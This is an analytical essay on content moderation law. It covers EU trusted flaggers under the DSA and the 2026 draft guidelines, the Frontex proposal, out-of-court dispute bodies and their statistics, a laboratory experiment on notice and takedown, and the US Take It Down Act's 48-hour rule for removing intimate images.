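Flaggers describe a job that costs them a lot and that platforms make harder. For Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, the researchers emailed the 46 flaggers on the public list in October 2025. They interviewed eight people from seven organisations, for about an hour each, and showed them screenshots of the public statement-of-reasons database. Two of the researchers coded the first three transcripts independently before the team agreed on six themes:

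- Platforms obstruct or fragment flaggers' work.
- Flaggers lack money, staff and training.
- Coordination with regulators is uneven.
- Platforms' incentives affect how they respond.
- It is often hard to establish that content is illegal.
- Public transparency data can misrepresent what flaggers do.

Seven people from five of the organisations then attended a 90-minute online workshop, and none disagreed with any theme. This helps confirm that the researchers had understood the interviews, but it is not independent evidence for the themes, which came from the same organisations.

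#### Scarce money

One organisation took six to seven months and more than 200 staff hours to become accredited. It then had to find content, save evidence, write reports, record when it sent them, and keep checking whether the platform had acted. Several interviewees did this work on top of their ordinary jobs, with no extra budget. One also worried about defending the evidence in court, unpaid, against a platform's lawyers.

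In the Media Diversity Institute's *Statement from Trusted Flaggers on the Digital Services Act negotiations*, 21 organisations that already flagged content for platforms asked lawmakers to remove proposed reporting duties, which they feared would keep NGOs out of the scheme. An interviewee told Sekwenz and colleagues that some organisations don't apply for trusted flagger status because they know they won't be paid.

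This probably favours claimants with commercial backing. An anti-piracy firm can charge its clients for notices, but a group that monitors racist abuse usually has no clients to charge. Sekwenz and colleagues expect some causes to be left without a flagger, particularly those of under-represented communities. The list of flaggers includes many child protection and anti-racism groups, so commercial backing isn't essential, but funding may well affect how many notices each flagger can send.

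#### Slow and awkward platforms

Before the DSA, one flagger emailed its reports to Meta. Now it has to use Meta's form, which accepts only 20 web addresses at a time, so it has to split long reports. Another interviewee described a platform that allows ten addresses at once, through a link that expires after an hour. One platform required a personal phone number to create an account, which is awkward when staff have already used theirs for private accounts.

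One flagger suspected that platforms make reporting difficult on purpose because removals cost them revenue. The researchers did not interview any platforms, so they heard only one side. The reporting forms could also be difficult because they are badly designed or because platforms fear impostors.

Platforms' replies also caused problems. One organisation was certain that it had reported content that was illegal under specific laws, but the platform replied that the content did not violate its terms of service. An Article 16 notice concerns the law, so this reply did not address it. An organisation reporting intellectual property infringements was more satisfied and described "a very high success rate", since these cases are clearer than political ones. But a high success rate shows only that platforms agree with the flagger, who may be wrong. Google granted nearly all the copyright requests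 it received in 2013, apparently including most of the questionable ones.

The paper concludes that trusted flagger status makes platforms act faster and more often, but its interviews support this only weakly. Several participants valued the status, but some found the new reporting channels slower than the old ones. The researchers did not compare trusted flaggers' notices with ordinary ones, and the workshop participants could not agree on how to measure priority. Some would measure response time from when the flagger submits a notice, and others from when the platform acknowledges it, which may happen much later or not at all.

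### Little public data, and many private schemes

Trusted flaggers send about 0.1 per cent of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to figures from the Commission's draft cited by Euroconsumers. BVDW says that many other platforms have received few or no such notices. The system therefore accounts for very little of what platforms remove, though it may matter a great deal to a particular flagger and the people it reports.

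The public database doesn't give a reliable count either. One interviewee's organisation had submitted dozens of notices, but perhaps fewer than ten appeared in it. Some interviewees suspected that platforms record these removals as breaches of their own rules, which would hide the flagger's role. Annual reports should help, but they show what the platform did with each notice, not whether it was correct. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, wants platforms to publish how many flagger notices they accept and reject.

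The missing error rate matters because it determines how closely a platform should check a flagger's notices. The earlier model, which used invented numbers, set the loss from removing lawful content at 60 and the cost of a careful check at 5. If a platform always removes what a flagger reports, the expected loss per notice is 60 times the flagger's error rate, so checking is worthwhile when the flagger is wrong more than about one time in twelve. An excellent flagger would hardly need checking on these numbers, but the DSA requires a diligent decision on every notice, and nobody outside the platforms can tell which flaggers are excellent.

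Trusted status doesn't guarantee accuracy. Most of the faulty copyright requests in the 2013 web search sample came through Google's programme for trusted senders. That programme is a poor guide to NGOs that write their notices by hand, but more relevant to anti-piracy firms that use software to find infringements.

Platforms can also still choose their own flaggers through voluntary schemes. A study for the Commission found 47 such schemes, 31 run by platforms, 12 by civil society organisations and four by governmental organisations. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, notes that the organisers often chose flaggers for their reputation. The schemes most commonly covered intellectual property, cyber violence and the protection of minors. They include YouTube's Priority Flagger programme and Meta's Trusted Partner programme,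 which accept organisations with expertise in any of the platform's policy areas.

The DSA does not prevent these schemes. An organisation that fails a coordinator's test, or never applies, can therefore still get quicker treatment by private agreement, without Article 22's duty to publish an annual report. These schemes can also help groups outside the EU, which cannot become trusted flaggers. In their *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), a reply to the draft guidelines, the two free expression organisations ask the Commission not to let the new system push such groups aside.

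### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 29 May 2026, together with the study of voluntary schemes, and took comments until 10 July. The *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) are meant to help coordinators and platforms apply Article 22. The guidelines would not be binding, but BVDW expects regulators and auditors to treat them as a benchmark.

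| Subject | What the Commission recommends | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Coordinators check that applicants are free from political or other influence that could undermine their objectivity | GNI: no explanation of what this means in practice |
| Reporting channels | Platforms set up dedicated channels and software access for flaggers | BVDW: Article 22 does not require either |
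| Speed | Platforms process flaggers' notices faster, on average, than others about the same type of content | BVDW: a few complex cases distort an average, so use the median |
| Independent checks | Platforms assess every notice themselves | EFF and ARTICLE 19: platforms may still check these notices less thoroughly |
| Annual reports | Flaggers list the law behind each notice, whether the platform disputed it and what happened | GNI: no separate figures for government flaggers |
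| Revocation | Coordinators investigate and hear the flagger first | Euroconsumers: allow more time after a first problem |

The recommendations on channels respond to many of the complaints from the interviews. If flaggers could submit notices through software, they would not have to split a report into batches of 20 addresses. BVDW is right that the law prescribes no particular technology, and it would be wasteful to build a special channel on a site that has never received a flagger's notice. A large platform that imposes a ten-address limit and a one-hour link is much harder to defend, because Article 22 requires technical measures that give flaggers priority.

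EFF and ARTICLE 19 are also concerned about differences between national laws. The Commission suggests that a well-supported notice may let a platform recognise that content is illegal in other member states too. This is plausible for child abuse images, but less so for alcohol advertising. One French flagger, an addiction charity, gives a contact address named after the Loi Évin, the French law that restricts such advertising. A post that breaks this law may be lawful elsewhere in the EU, and a platform that removes it everywhere would be applying French rules to people in other countries.

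GNI's most useful proposal is to make government-affiliated flaggers reapply every two years and meet minimum standards for the quality of their notices. Flaggers keep their status indefinitely unless a coordinator acts, so an organisation could change its leadership, funding or purpose and still have its notices prioritised. Private flaggers' funding and ownership can also change, so there is a good argument for reviewing them too, though the 200-hour application is a reason to make the review much simpler for small NGOs.

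The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines before the end of 2026, and they still appeared to be a draft in early December. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), on which the national coordinators sit, did not mention them in its press statement on its 19 November meeting.

#### Separating notices from orders

Under Article 9 of the DSA, national courts and administrative authorities can send platforms orders to act against illegal content. An order must give its legal basis and reasons, and explain how the platform and the uploader can challenge it. A trusted flagger can submit a notice without approval from a court or authority, and the platform may reject it.

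According to Jahangir, the Commission recommends that authorities that can issue these orders should not also be trusted flaggers. A department of such an authority could qualify if it cannot issue orders itself and has enough autonomy in its management and operations. The Commission's example of good practice is a coordinator that refuses trusted flagger status to a market surveillance authority because platforms could not tell in which capacity it was writing to them. Its example of poor practice is a platform that treats an autonomous department's notices as orders.

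GNI thinks the exception for autonomous departments is too vague, since the draft doesn't explain how much autonomy is enough. It adds that a police unit without the power to issue orders may still be investigating the person whose post it reports. EFF and ARTICLE 19 say coordinators should generally refuse trusted flagger status to law enforcement bodies, because platforms might treat their notices as removal orders without the safeguards that apply to real orders. The DSA is less restrictive, since its preamble mentions police units that report terrorist content as possible trusted flaggers.

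### Frontex as a test case

On 27 October 2026, five months after publishing the draft, the Commission proposed a reform of Frontex, the EU's border agency, that fits poorly with it. The reform includes an Online Monitoring and Response Centre, which would monitor public social media posts, notify platforms of illegal content and apply to become a trusted flagger. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content or hand over information about users.

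The Commission argues that smuggling networks use social media to organise unauthorised border crossings and adapt quickly. It also says the proposal keeps notices and orders separate, because platforms would still decide on notices and national authorities would still decide on orders. Its case is partly sensible, since an advert for places on a smuggler's boat is probably illegal in any member state, and a border agency should be good at recognising one.

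The European Commission's plan to give Frontex trusted flagger status quickly drew opposition. *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a member of the European Parliament who said it would put online speech "under a border agency's watch". *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status* (Gullo, 2026), published by EFF, reports that EFF and 27 other rights organisations asked the Commission to withdraw the plan on 17 November. In their letter, quoted by Jahangir, the organisations predict that platforms will treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders". They also doubt that national authorities would be independent enough to refuse requests from an EU agency.

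Asha Allen, who heads the European office of the Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that the proposal contradicts the Commission's draft guidelines. It may not contradict their literal wording, because paragraph 31 concerns national authorities that can issue orders, and Frontex is an EU agency that could only request them. But the reason for the paragraph applies almost as well to Frontex. A platform that rejects a Frontex notice would know that the agency can ask a national authority for an order on the same post, and might decide that refusing is not worth the trouble.

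Another problem is that the centre would monitor a good deal of speech that it could not properly flag. Besides smuggling and violence at borders, it would cover disinformation and the "instrumentalisation" of migration, which usually means a foreign government using migrants to pressure the EU. False or one-sided claims about migration are often lawful, and trusted flagger status gives priority only to notices about illegal content.

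Frontex doesn't need special status to report smugglers, because anyone can submit notices under Article 16. Accreditation would add speed and a presumption of reliability. Speed may help when a boat is due to leave that night, but the agency's critics worry about the presumption, and platforms would find it hard to give Frontex one without the other. The Commission could keep more of the benefit at less risk by limiting the centre to smuggling offers and dropping its power to request orders.

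Uploaders would have difficulty noticing any misuse. The draft guidelines recommend that a statement of reasons mention when a trusted flagger's notice led to the decision, but Article 17 requires the flagger's name only where strictly necessary. A volunteer who posts about rescuing migrants at sea might learn that a trusted flagger had reported the post, but not that the flagger was the border agency. GNI's proposal that these statements disclose a flagger's links to government would fix this with very little burden on platforms.

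## Independent review after a removal

Under the DSA, an uploader whose post is removed after a trusted flagger's notice can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. This is cheaper than going to court, and the body has no stake in the outcome, unlike the claimant who receives a copyright counter-notice. The review comes too late to prevent the original loss, but it can reverse mistakes, and it may make platforms more careful if losing a dispute has consequences for them.

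### The maze experiment

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, tested both effects in a laboratory at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. They paired 148 students, with one in each pair acting as the platform and the other as a content creator. The instructions called the roles only player A and player B.

In each round, the platform had 15 seconds to say whether a maze had a solution. Answering yes meant taking content down, and no meant keeping it up. Half the mazes had a solution. The creator could study the same maze for 30 seconds, because creators usually know their own content better than a platform does.

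Both players started each round with 10 tokens, and the payoffs imitated notice and takedown:

- A takedown cost the creator 4 tokens and the platform nothing, whether or not it was correct.
- Each wrong decision to keep content up added 10 percentage points to the risk that the platform would lose all its earnings from that set of five rounds.
- The creator could object for 2 tokens. The computer ignored three-quarters of objections. The rest gave the platform a choice between losing 1 token and changing its answer.

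With these payoffs, creators do worse on average by objecting to a takedown. A creator who accepts keeps 6 tokens. One who objects ends up with 8 if the platform reverses its decision and 4 otherwise, for an average of at most 5.

Everyone played 15 rounds under these rules. For the next 15 rounds, 72 students kept the same rules, while the other 76 gained access to an outside reviewer, which the researchers had programmed to be right every time. A creator whose objection had failed could pay 5 tokens to take the dispute to this reviewer. If the creator won, the platform had to reverse its decision and pay the creator 8 tokens. After a takedown, creators who used the reviewer earned 11 tokens for the round if they won and lost 1 if they did not. Giving up earned 6 tokens, so using the reviewer was worthwhile only for a creator at least 58 per cent sure of being right.

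| Last 15 rounds | Without outside review | With outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong takedowns, as a share of all first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Wrong decisions to keep content up | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that drew an objection | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

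Platforms made fewer wrong takedowns but also left up more content they should have removed. Their overall error rate on first decisions fell only from 42 to 37 per cent, which could be chance. They improved only on easy mazes. Most of the improvement came from the reviewer itself. Creators took 90 of the 97 eligible disputes to the reviewer and won 58.

The reviewer never made mistakes, so much of the rise in correct outcomes was guaranteed once creators started complaining. The experiment is better evidence on whether people will use a costly review process that works, and they clearly did. Without one, they learned to give up, and the share of takedowns that drew an objection fell from 20 per cent in the first half of the experiment to 12 per cent in the second.

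The size of the effect is also uncertain. The students who later got the reviewer had already reached correct outcomes 70 per cent of the time before then, so their improvement to 75 per cent was not statistically significant. Fiala and Husovec think this is because platforms make more mistakes as they gain experience, which would make the other group the fairer comparison. This is plausible, since the other group's first decisions got worse over time.

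A laboratory game can show how people respond to incentives, but not how much over-removal a real dispute body would prevent, because real reviewers make mistakes and take weeks to decide. This game also had no claimant or audience, so wrongly keeping content up harmed only the platform, which risked a penalty.

### Articles 20 and 21

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms to run an internal complaints system. Uploaders can use it to contest a removal or suspension, and people who reported content can use it if the platform left the content up. Platforms may not leave decisions on these complaints entirely to software. According to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe, users contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years and won 30 per cent of the time.

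Under Article 21, users can then go to a certified dispute body. National regulators certify these bodies, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), looks for expertise, independence, impartiality and clear rules of procedure. Etteldorf reports that it certified the first German body, User Rights, in August 2024. Users choose which body hears their case, and the body should normally decide within 90 days.

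The idea came partly from Fiala and Husovec, and the Commission's 2020 draft followed their design closely. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, trace how the final law departed from it:

| | The experiment | The DSA in practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the complainant pays | A fee, which the platform reimburses if the complainant wins | Nothing |
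| When the platform pays | Only if it loses | Whether it wins or loses |
| Effect of a ruling | The platform must comply | The platform must engage in good faith but can refuse to comply |

Lawmakers made the rulings non-binding because they feared handing the work of courts to private bodies. The law lets these bodies charge users a nominal fee, but competition has eliminated it because users can choose a free body. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Ireland, announced a €5 fee but never charged it. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026.

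Sullivan and colleagues write from the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group for platforms, so their objection to fees that platforms pay is unsurprising, but they are right about the incentives. A platform that pays the same fee for a correct decision as for a wrong one saves money only by having fewer disputes, and users have no reason to hold back a weak complaint. Charging users a fee might deter people whose only loss is a single post, though nobody has yet tested how large that effect would be.

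The bodies earn their income from disputes that users bring to them, so a body known for siding with users could attract more business. Appeals Centre Europe could also conceivably be biased in Meta's favor. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, it started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. There is no evidence that either source of funding has affected its rulings, and it often overturns Meta's decisions.

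### Why most rulings are defaults

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, accepted about 12,400 as eligible and made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

In 7,378 of those decisions, or 72 per cent, nobody reviewed the content. The centre can decide for the user by default if a platform doesn't send the disputed material within 30 days. A default decision doesn't show whether the platform's original decision was wrong. The centre decided the other 2,907 disputes on the merits, and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59 per cent.

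If the defaults count as wins, users won 88 per cent of the time. Courthouse News mistakenly counted defaults as wins when it covered the centre's first report, citing a success rate of more than three in four as evidence of "how often the platforms got it wrong".

| What the user disputed | Defaults | Decisions on the merits | Platform overturned on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content left up | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
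| Content removed | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Nearly all decisions | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The centre says that some platforms claim they cannot find the content, while others send material of little use, such as the user's profile text. YouTube had sent nothing by the time of the first report. In *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a spokesperson said this was because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. YouTube and the centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has started sending content.

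User Rights has the same problem. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, and in 72.1 per cent of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Two of the authors work for User Rights and the others work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, but they disclose how many rulings lacked the information for a full review.

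The centre's remit is also narrow. It checks decisions against the platform's own rules and does not rule on whether content is illegal. It excludes copyright, so a European creator facing false strikes like those alleged in India could not use it. Other bodies cover some of these gaps. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, decides complaints about illegal content, including deepfakes.

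### Whether platforms comply

User Rights asks platforms what they did after each ruling. The content ended up as User Rights thought it should in about 90 per cent of its TikTok cases, compared with around 13 per cent for Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so there was nothing to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and less than 7 per cent at Meta.

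Many of these complainants succeeded without a ruling. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the complaint to the platform, which can reverse its decision immediately. Platforms did so in 35.8 per cent of completed cases, though the rate at one platform was only about 2 per cent. This suggests that outside review helps partly by getting someone at the platform to look again.

Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't receive consistent information about whether platforms comply with its decisions. It had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes that three civil society groups brought about content left up, but knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists five problem areas: compliance, eligibility, the exchange of case information, fees, and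 how platforms tell users that dispute settlement bodies exist.

### Why appealed cases are not a random sample

Even the 59 per cent figure does not estimate how often platforms get moderation wrong, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform removes 10,000 posts and 500 of the removals are mistakes. If uploaders appeal 20 per cent of the mistaken removals and 1 per cent of the correct ones, the reviewer gets 100 valid complaints and 95 invalid ones. It overturns 51 per cent of the removals it sees, although only 5 per cent of all removals were wrong.

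The overturn rate can also change while the platform's accuracy stays the same. If a simpler form doubled the number of bad complaints, the reviewer would overturn only 34 per cent.

The maze experiment shows the same effect with real choices and known answers. When outside review was available, about 40 per cent of takedowns were wrong, but creators won 64 per cent of the disputes they took to the reviewer.

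The three civil society groups, which specialise in finding hate speech, brought nearly half of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed about content that platforms left up. They won 68 per cent of their cases, and one of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84 per cent. These results are good evidence that platforms miss a lot of hate speech, especially in smaller languages, but a random sample of reported posts would probably have a lower success rate.

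Platforms also affect the sample, because they can settle the most obvious mistakes early or withhold the content and accept a default. It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the overturn rate.

### When the platform refuses to remove content

The bodies also hear claimants whose reports a platform has rejected. At Appeals Centre Europe, 39 per cent of eligible disputes were requests to take content down, but these made up nearly three-quarters of the decisions on the merits.

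HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, describes in *Rights without reach* how it reported 301 posts and comments on five large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. Its lawyers had checked each one and included only those very likely to be illegal, such as incitement to hatred and defamation. After a simple report, platforms removed 44 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025. The success rate of internal complaints fell from 24 to 7.2 per cent.

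HateAid also took 50 cases to four dispute bodies, which had decided only 25 of them by mid-August 2025. Twenty of those decisions confirmed that the content was illegal, and platforms removed it in about two-thirds of those 20 cases. User Rights did well, but the Maltese body ADROIT had decided none of its 11 cases and the Austrian body RTR had decided one of 14. After all the stages, 57 per cent of the reported content was gone.

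HateAid's own lawyers judged what was illegal, and it says its sample is not representative. The delays are harder to dispute, because counting undecided cases requires no legal judgement. Delays also matter more for some claimants than for uploaders, since a threat that stays up for three months has probably done most of its harm, while a wrongly removed holiday photograph is still worth restoring.

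The procedure also raises a fairness problem for the person who posted the disputed content. The centre's description of it mentions the complainant and the platform but gives the poster no role, though the poster might have context the other two lack, such as evidence that a remark was a quotation.

HateAid also complained that Facebook required at least 15 clicks to report an illegal threat, compared with five to report it as a breach of Facebook's rules. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of Meta's commitments binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool within two clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

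Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers Meta's improvements superficial and notes that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem. Outside review currently offers little help with these suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 4,600 disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent it the content in fewer than 100 of them.

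## Removal of intimate images within 48 hours under the US Take It Down Act

Someone who wants a holiday photograph restored can probably wait 65 days for a dispute body to decide, but someone whose former partner has posted a naked photograph of her cannot, because strangers will have copied it long before then. She also knows whether she agreed to its publication, which no reviewer can learn by looking at the picture. She has a better claim than a film studio or a football league to decide what comes down, and the US Take It Down Act now comes close to letting her.

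President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 19 May 2025. The Act made it a federal crime, with some exceptions, to publish someone's intimate images without consent. It also gave websites and apps a year to set up a procedure for removing such images when the person shown asks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, traces the law to October 2023, when classmates of two high school students took public photos from the students' social media profiles and put them through "nudify" tools, which use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude.

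### What a valid request contains

A request must be in writing and include four things:

- the signature of the person shown, or of somebody authorised to act for them;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform establish this;
- contact details.

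The person must be identifiable from a face, a likeness or another feature, such as a birthmark. A parent can file for a child, according to Orrick's law firm summary *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A stranger who objects to the image cannot file. The requester doesn't need an account, and the FTC's guide for businesses suggests letting people report an image directly from the post.

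The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts" to remove any known identical copies. The FTC tells platforms that people do not have to report each copy, which spares victims some of the searching that the composer Maria Schneider complained about. But as Orrick points out, nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable efforts. A cropped version may also not count as identical. AI tools make this worse because they can produce many different fakes of the same person, who has to report each one.

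The FTC also encourages platforms to use hashing, which turns an image into a short code so that software can recognise it if somebody uploads it again. Platforms can share the codes through StopNCII.org, a service for images of adults, so that other sites can block the same image. This is very useful to victims, but if the original request was false, sharing the code would spread the mistake to other sites.

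A platform that doesn't reasonably comply risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC can also pursue non-profits, which are normally outside much of its authority. The removal section does not mention lawsuits by victims, so someone whose request a platform ignores depends on the FTC to act.

The Act covers AI-made images as "digital forgeries", which it defines as intimate depictions that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. The term appears in the definitions and the criminal section but not in the removal section. The FTC tells platforms in its guide that they must also remove forgeries, and a court would probably agree, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate depiction.

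### Comparison with a copyright notice

| | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
| If the platform ignores a valid one | It loses a defence that it may need in court | It risks a penalty from the FTC |
| Deadline | "Promptly" | 48 hours |
| Sworn under penalty of perjury | That the sender may act for the owner | Nothing |
| Copies elsewhere on the platform | Only the material that the notice identifies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
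| Telling the uploader | Necessary for full protection | No duty |
| Counter-notice | Yes | No |
| Penalty for a false claim | Damages for a knowing misrepresentation | None in the removal section |
| Protection for good-faith removal | Yes, with duties towards the uploader | Yes, if the unlawful publication was "apparent" |

The last row matters because the Act doesn't define a "valid" request. *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, sets out two possible readings. A request may be valid as soon as it contains the four items, in which case the platform must remove the image without asking whether the claim is true. Or it may be valid only if the image really is an intimate picture published without consent, in which case somebody has to look at the image and judge.

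The Act protects good-faith removal when unlawful publication is apparent. This fits better with the reading that platforms must judge each request, since a platform has to look at an image to see whether that is apparent. The FTC's advice that platforms should tell people if they did not remove an image, and why, also fits that reading better. But under either reading, a platform worried about penalties has good reason to remove an image whenever the form is complete. Losing the protection by removing images without checking them would rarely matter, because most platforms' terms of service already let them remove what they like.

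Congress had some reason not to copy copyright law's counter-notice procedure. Under that procedure, a victim would have about two weeks to find a lawyer and sue, or the image would go back up. Exchanging contact details could also endanger a victim hiding from the person who posted the image.

A platform can remove an image quickly and still let the uploader object. It could take the image down at once, tell the uploader, and keep the image down while somebody considers any objection. If the request turns out to be wrong, the uploader has lost some time, but the platform can put the image back. Taking down a leaked photograph later does not undo the damage done while it was up. The Act probably allows this process, and Orrick advises platforms to notify both sides of the final decision. But no rule requires platforms to hear objections, and they save money by not doing so.

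### What the depicted person knows

Most adult pornography is lawful, and a consensual image can look exactly like a non-consensual one. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* therefore supports leaving the removal request to the person shown. It calls the burden on victims undeniable, but argues that their request is the only way for a platform to know for sure that an image is not lawful pornography.

People depicted in intimate images have a stronger claim to know what was authorized than copyright owners do. Viacom seems to have lost track of its own uploads, but people generally remember whether they agreed to put an intimate image of themselves online. In criminal cases under the Act, agreeing to have the picture taken does not count as agreeing to its publication, and neither does sending it to one person.

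But consent is only one of the facts that settle a request.

| Question | What the person shown knows | Who else could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Did they agree to publication? | Nearly everything | The uploader may have a contract or messages |
| Is the requester the person in the picture? | The answer, but an impostor will give the same one | The platform, by asking for proof |
| Is it really a picture of them? | Usually, though a lookalike or a faceless picture may be hard to tell | The uploader or the original source |
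| Is it intimate in the Act's sense? | No more than anyone else | A moderator who looks at it |
| Is it newsworthy? | No more than anyone else, and they have reason to say no | An editor or a court |

Even consent can be hard to determine. ZwillGen expects platforms to receive requests from people who consented and later changed their minds, or who agreed to one use of an image and then found it used in another way. The Act defines consent as a voluntary authorisation, free from force or fraud, but doesn't mention withdrawing it. An adult performer and a studio could sincerely disagree about whether a film she signed a contract for and now regrets is still consensual.

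Checking a requester's identity is hard. A platform could ask for a photograph to compare with the image, but that is a lot to ask of someone whose photographs are already being misused.

The depicted person knows whether they consented, but this knowledge helps least in judging whether an image is newsworthy. Suppose a newspaper publishes an intimate photograph that a politician sent to an employee. If the politician requested its removal, they would be telling the truth about not consenting. The Act's criminal section requires that the image is "not a matter of public concern", but the removal section has no such condition. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and other groups objected to this in a letter to senators in February 2025. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* quotes them calling the removal procedure "likely unconstitutional".

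### Warnings about false requests

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims, supports criminal laws against publishing these images. But it called the removal provision "highly susceptible to misuse" and likely to be counterproductive for victims, according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*. The National Association of Attorneys General, in *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, reports that both the Initiative and the libertarian Cato Institute compared the provision unfavourably with the copyright removal procedure. It adds that protecting platforms from liability encourages them to remove images quickly without adequately checking them.

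EFF asked Congress to protect lawful speech and include safeguards for encryption, but Congress made neither change (EFF, 2025). The Act exempts email but not private messaging services, and a service that cannot read its users' encrypted messages has no obvious way to search them for copies of a reported image.

EFF also gave an example of speech that the bill could silence. Somebody had played a fake video of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet on monitors at the US housing department, and people then shared the video online. The Act presumably doesn't cover this video, because a removal request must concern an intimate depiction. The example works better as a warning that platforms might remove such speech if they treat any complete form as valid.

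Because the removal rule covers only intimate images, false requests are less dangerous than false copyright notices in one respect. A moderator can see in a few seconds that a court order or a restaurant's menu contains no nudity. The lawful material most at risk is therefore adult performers' own work, along with some art, sex education and journalism. A rival who wants a performer's page removed would have to impersonate her or someone who appears with her, but an impostor could supply most of what the form requires.

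Platforms do not appear to have published counts of requests received, refused or later found to be false. Techdirt has asked them to add these figures to their transparency reports, and says the procedure may help victims, be wildly abused, or both. EFF has promised to press platforms for the same information. Without these figures, warnings of abuse are predictions based largely on experience with copyright notices.

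Not all of the experience with copyright notices counts against the Act. Some of the people who sent them to Google in 2013 were actually trying to get photographs of themselves removed. Those whose photographs were intimate now have a law that fits their complaint, so they have less reason to misuse copyright.

### How strongly the penalty pushes platforms

The effect of the maximum penalty on what platforms remove depends on how often the FTC imposes it. Suppose that wrongly removing an image costs a platform an invented figure of $5 in annoyed users. If the FTC fines the platform the full $53,088 for one in every thousand valid requests that it ignores, the expected cost of ignoring a valid request is about $53. The platform then minimises its expected costs by removing any image with more than about a 9 per cent chance of breaking the law. If the FTC instead fines it for one in ten thousand,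 the threshold is nearly 50 per cent.

A neutral decider would also remove on weak evidence, at a threshold of about 6 per cent in the earlier model. A fairly active FTC might therefore push platforms to remove about as readily as they should. A very active one would make them remove too readily, and an inactive one would leave victims dependent on platforms' goodwill. None of these figures includes bad publicity, which probably matters more to a large platform than $53 does.

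### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Discord and the dating company Bumble, to remind them of their new duties. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report a platform that ignored a valid request or has no procedure for making one. In *One Year After the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), RAINN, a US organisation for survivors of sexual violence, welcomed the site as a direct way to hold platforms accountable. Neither complaint covers wrongful removal, so the site will produce evidence of under-removal but not of over-removal.

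The next day the FTC sent letters warning 12 companies offering nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave people no way to request removal. The letters gave each company 48 hours to get in touch but did not include a formal finding.

The FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the removal section by early December 2026. In late September it was still asking the public for reports, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The closest case is a suit the FTC announced in October against Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sextortion, meaning threats to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or does what the sender wants. The FTC alleges that the company misled customers into believing it would identify and stop the criminals. The suit concerns deceptive selling, so it doesn't test the 48-hour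 duty.

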